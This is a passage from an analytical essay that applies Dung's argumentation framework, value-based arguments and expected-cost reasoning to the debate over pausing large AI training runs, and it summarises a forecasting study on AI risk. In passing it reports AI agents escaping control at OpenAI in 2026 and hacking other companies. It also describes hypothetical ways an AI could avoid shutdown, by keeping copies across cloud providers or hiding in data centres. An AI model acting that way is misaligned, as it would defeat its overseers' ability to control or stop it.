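The surveillance argument (B) runs:

1. A pause does no good unless governments enforce it.
2. Enforcing it would take an exhaustive surveillance state.
3. Such a state would be worse than going without a pause.
4. So governments should not pause the largest runs.

The pause argument is precautionary. The surveillance argument is a plain argument from negative consequences if governments would need the surveillance from the first day, or a slippery slope argument if the surveillance would grow by steps, as in Barnett's fuller version. The slippery-slope reading is more charitable, because inspectors can find a building with a hundred thousand chips without watching ordinary citizens.

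The surveillance argument is a rebutting defeater on either reading. It gives a reason against pausing but no reason to doubt that AI is dangerous, so someone could agree with Hendrycks about the danger and with Hodak about the pause.

The second premise of the pause argument is weaker than it looks, because companies that could block narrow rules might block a pause too. Hendrycks can answer that voters have changed what politicians can do. But if public support is now strong enough to pass a pause, it may also be strong enough to pass narrow rules. He would then need another reason to prefer a pause to narrow rules.

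His remark about healthcare supports the fourth premise only weakly. A pause delays few cures if hardly anyone is working on them, but a hospital or drug company can use a general-purpose model whose developer has no healthcare team.

### Burdens and open questions

Hendrycks has the burden of proving that the danger exists and that a pause would reduce it. Hodak has the burden of proving the claim about surveillance, a prediction that needs evidence like any other. How strong each case must be depends on how harmful a mistake would be. The table applies the critical questions that matter most here.

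| Question | Best available answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the threat from AI credible? | AI agents escaped control at OpenAI in 2026, but nothing like extinction has happened. | Partly answered |
| What would people give up? | They would keep existing services. The value of stronger general models is in dispute. | Partly answered |
| Would a milder measure work nearly as well? | Companies blocked narrow rules, so nobody has seen how well they work. | Unanswered |
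| What evidence would end the pause? | Nobody has an agreed test of safety. | Unanswered |
| What would push governments from inspecting data centres to watching citizens? | Cheaper chips and better algorithms would let more people train dangerous models. | Answered |
| Why wouldn't governments give up on enforcement instead? | Some would think the danger too great, but many treaties have simply lapsed. | Unanswered |
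| How likely is a surveillance state without a pause? | Stronger AI could also help governments watch people. | Unanswered |

*Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's 2023 review of an online debate about pausing AI, summarises an argument by the researcher Quintin Pope that AI tends to concentrate power, because AI systems may serve a dictator more loyally than people do. If Pope is right, a pause might make one kind of surveillance state more likely and another kind less likely. Hodak's argument therefore depends on how the increase in one risk compares with the decrease in the other.

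### Dung's method

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published *On the Acceptability of Arguments*, which gives a method for working out which arguments to accept when they attack one another. The paper starts from the old saying that the one who has the last word laughs best. The method requires only a list of the arguments and a list of which attacks which, regardless of what they are about.

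One way to apply it uses three labels:

- Accept an argument if nothing attacks it, or if every argument that attacks it has been rejected.
- Reject an argument if at least one accepted argument attacks it.
- Leave an argument undecided if these rules never settle it.

When the pause argument (A) is alone, nothing attacks it, so we accept it. Hodak's surveillance argument (B) attacks A. Nothing attacks B, so we now accept B and reject A.

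A supporter of the pause can reply that governments can monitor large data centres without watching citizens (C). In the version that Alexander describes, states would track high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries outside the agreement. The AI Futures Project's estimate that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips supports this reply. C attacks B, and nothing attacks C, so C is accepted, B is rejected, and A is accepted again, which logicians call reinstatement. C removes the objection to A but gives no new reason to pause.

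Hodak's side can answer with Barnett's point that cheaper chips and better algorithms would make monitoring data centres less and less effective. Alexander thinks people could eventually train a powerful AI on a laptop. B and C now attack each other.

| Attacks so far | Pause (A) | Surveillance (B) | Monitoring (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | accepted | | |
| B attacks A | rejected | accepted | |
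| B attacks A, C attacks B | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| B attacks A, B and C attack each other | undecided | undecided | undecided |

In the last row, nobody can accept B without first rejecting C, or accept C without first rejecting B. Dung's theory still applies. In this theory, a person can hold a set of arguments together if no member attacks another and the members together attack every argument that attacks any of them. Such a set is a preferred extension if no larger one contains it. There are two preferred extensions here, one containing only the surveillance argument and the other containing the pause argument and the monitoring reply. Either position is defensible, but a cautious reasoner who accepts only arguments found in both extensions accepts none of the three.

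The deadlock between Chalmers and the "complexity brake" in *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* has the same form, and it too leaves two extensions.

### How the drawing affects the result

The verdict depends on how the analyst draws the attacks, even if everything said stays the same. Suppose the analyst writes the point about laptops as a separate argument, D, which attacks C, and nobody answers it. Then D is accepted, C is rejected, B is accepted again and A is rejected, so Hodak wins outright.

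Drawing B and C as attacking each other seems fairer, because "monitoring data centres is enough" and "monitoring data centres isn't enough" contradict each other and both have some evidence. It would be better still to date the claims, since they don't conflict if they are about different years. Training one of today's largest models takes a huge number of chips in one or a few places, so monitoring could probably catch it now, but it might not catch someone training an equally capable model in 2045.

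That leaves the proposal ambiguous. If "the biggest training runs" means runs above a fixed size, enforcement stays fairly easy, but better algorithms will eventually produce dangerous models below the limit. If governments lower the limit as algorithms improve, the pause keeps working, but they have to watch more and more computers. Hodak's objection is weak against a fixed limit but becomes much stronger if the limit falls.

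Alexander replies differently to fears of tyranny. He thinks treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work, and that people who support a ban on AI would stop supporting it once it interfered with their laptops. This attacks B, but it doesn't help Hendrycks much. If governments would abandon the pause as soon as enforcement became unpleasant, the pause wouldn't reduce the danger for long, so the same reply also attacks A. An analyst who drew only the attack on B would wrongly reinstate the pause argument.

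### What the method leaves out

Dung's original method gives all attacks equal weight, so a far-fetched objection defeats a well-supported argument if nobody has answered it. This is one reason to be wary of assuming that the last argument made is the best. The method also doesn't represent probabilities, so the diagram would look the same whether B was 5% or 95% likely to be right about surveillance.

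It also leaves out values. In 2003, Trevor Bench-Capon proposed a remedy in which each argument promotes a value, and an attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's. Suppose the pause argument (A) promotes survival and the surveillance argument (B) promotes liberty. For someone who always puts survival first, B no longer defeats A, and the dispute about monitoring no longer affects the outcome. But a fixed ranking is crude, because taken literally it would have that person accept a police state to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction.

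Most people care about both values and want to know how much of each is at stake. They need numbers, or at least ranges, to judge that.

### Adding costs and probabilities

All the numbers in this comparison are invented. Let a catastrophe count as a loss of 100 and a lasting surveillance state as a loss of 40, and let the benefits that people forgo during a pause count as a loss of 2. Suppose that:

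- Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 10%.
- If monitoring data centres is enough, a pause cuts that chance to 6%.
- If it isn't enough, there is a 30% chance that governments build a surveillance state, which makes the pause work. Otherwise they give up, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% again.

The expected costs are then:

No pause: 0.10 × 100 = 10

Pause, monitoring is enough: 0.06 × 100 + 2 = 8

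Pause, monitoring isn't enough: 0.3 × (40 + 6) + 0.7 × 10 + 2 = 22.8

Let q be the probability that monitoring isn't enough. A pause is better when

(1 − q) × 8 + q × 22.8 < 10

which means that q has to be below 2/14.8, or about 13.5%. So someone who accepts these numbers should support the pause only if they are at least 86% or so confident in the monitoring reply. Dung's method left the dispute between B and C undecided, and this calculation shows how much confidence in C the pause would need.

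The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | The pause is better if q is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 13.5% |
| A surveillance state counts as a loss of 20 | 23% |
| The pause cuts the risk to 4% when it works | 25% |
| Governments are only 5% likely to build a surveillance state | 34% |
| The risk is 2% without a pause and 1.2% with one | never |

The result also depends heavily on how much people would forgo. If that loss were above 4, the pause would be worse even if monitoring worked perfectly. The loss from an indefinite pause could easily be higher than that. In 2023 Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought a world that never got AI had more than a 50% chance of extinction or steep decline within a century. He still saw a case for short, carefully designed pauses, because they could make AI safer without delaying it for long.

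One objection is that nobody knows these probabilities. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, explains the problem with a die. One face definitely has a star, and three others might. If asked how confident to be of rolling a star, someone could reasonably say 1/6, counting only the known star, but if asked whether a star could come up, they might say 4/6, counting the possible stars too. CSET recommends methods that report both figures, called belief and plausibility, because uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance and only a little from chance.

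We can do roughly the same here by running the comparison at both ends of the risk range. If the evidence allows any risk from 2% to 10%, and a pause would reduce that risk by the same proportion throughout, then pausing is the worse option at 2% and may be the better one at 10%. An honest assessor would report both results instead of using the 6% midpoint.

### Three checks on the assessor

People tend to test arguments they dislike more severely, so it helps to ask whether the same evidence would seem good enough if it supported the other side. Alexander called it "silly to worry about world dictatorships", partly because treaties have a record of failing in less dramatic ways. A critic could ask why a lack of precedents counts against tyranny and not against destruction by AI. Alexander could reasonably answer that there have been many treaties and no superintelligence, so only the fear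 of tyranny has a record to contradict it. But a supporter of Hodak could similarly reply that no treaty has ever had to control something people can copy and run on a laptop. Anyone who accepts Alexander's answer should take that reply seriously too.

It is also easy to count one consideration twice. Opponents of a pause often cite cheap computing both as the reason enforcement would need a police state and as the reason the pause would fail. Either could happen, but they can't both fully happen in the same future. If governments watch everyone, the pause probably holds, and if they give up on enforcement, no police state results. The expected-cost comparison avoids counting both in full by treating them as separate cases, split 30 to 70. Supporters of a pause can make a similar mistake by allowing for caution at several stages, as Manson warned. If the 40 for a surveillance state already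 includes the loss of AI's benefits, adding the 2 as well counts that loss twice.

Before looking at new evidence, an assessor should write down what would change the verdict. In the dispute about monitoring, someone might write, "If a team trains a model as capable as today's best for under $1 million before 2032, I'll stop relying on data-centre inspections." The wording should be precise, because two people who agree on a vague test could both claim to have won. For example, an AI system could "avoid being shut down" by renting space from several cloud companies and keeping a spare copy on each, or by breaking into secure data centres and hiding there, which is far harder.

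### Sceptics and worried forecasters work together

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a thorough version of this last check in April and May 2023. It organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what would settle it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited 11 people who were sceptical about existential risk from AI and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The worried group were all experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in the effective altruism movement.

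For eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31 hours. They were asked about "existential catastrophe", which meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the human population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

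| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that beats people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

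The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group's median fell. The arguments had less effect than this suggests, because three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides disagreed because they misunderstood each other. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well. They also largely agreed on whether very capable AI was coming, but they disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human being, and how well society would respond. More general habits of thought underlay these disagreements. The sceptics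 started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar body, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only 5%. One person's estimate could still change a lot. A crux about as useful as the best ones might move a worried participant from 25% to 6.2% if an event with a 20% chance happened, and to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by probability, those two figures have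 to average 25%, because anyone who expected the evidence to lower their estimate overall should have lowered it already.

The sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The escape of AI agents at OpenAI in 2026 looks like a partial demonstration, though hacking other companies isn't the same as surviving determined attempts at shutdown. The worried group cared more about progress in alignment research, so evidence that would persuade one side might barely change the other's view. Both groups also found it informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds. That is sensible if those peers have learned something, but less so if they are all waiting for each other.

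This result may not generalise far. The group was small, at twenty-two people, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports somewhat more hopeful results from such projects among scholars. About 34% of participants said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and about 41% gave a more complicated answer. Several said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. But scholars can often run a study together to see who is right, which isn't possible when the dispute is about human extinction.

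The two sides may be able to agree on a policy without agreeing on the probability. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The gap between the medians matters only for measures that become justified at a probability between 0.12% and 20%, and Hendrycks's pause is probably one of those.

Argument seems to work better on narrower questions. According to Alexander, most people in the 2023 debate about pausing AI "posted their manifesto and went home". But David Manheim, who had defended a pause tied to regulation, ended the debate thinking that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued, and that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He also concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. One such prediction is that inspectors could find a hidden cluster of chips, which two governments could test by hiding a few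 clusters and sending inspectors to look for them.
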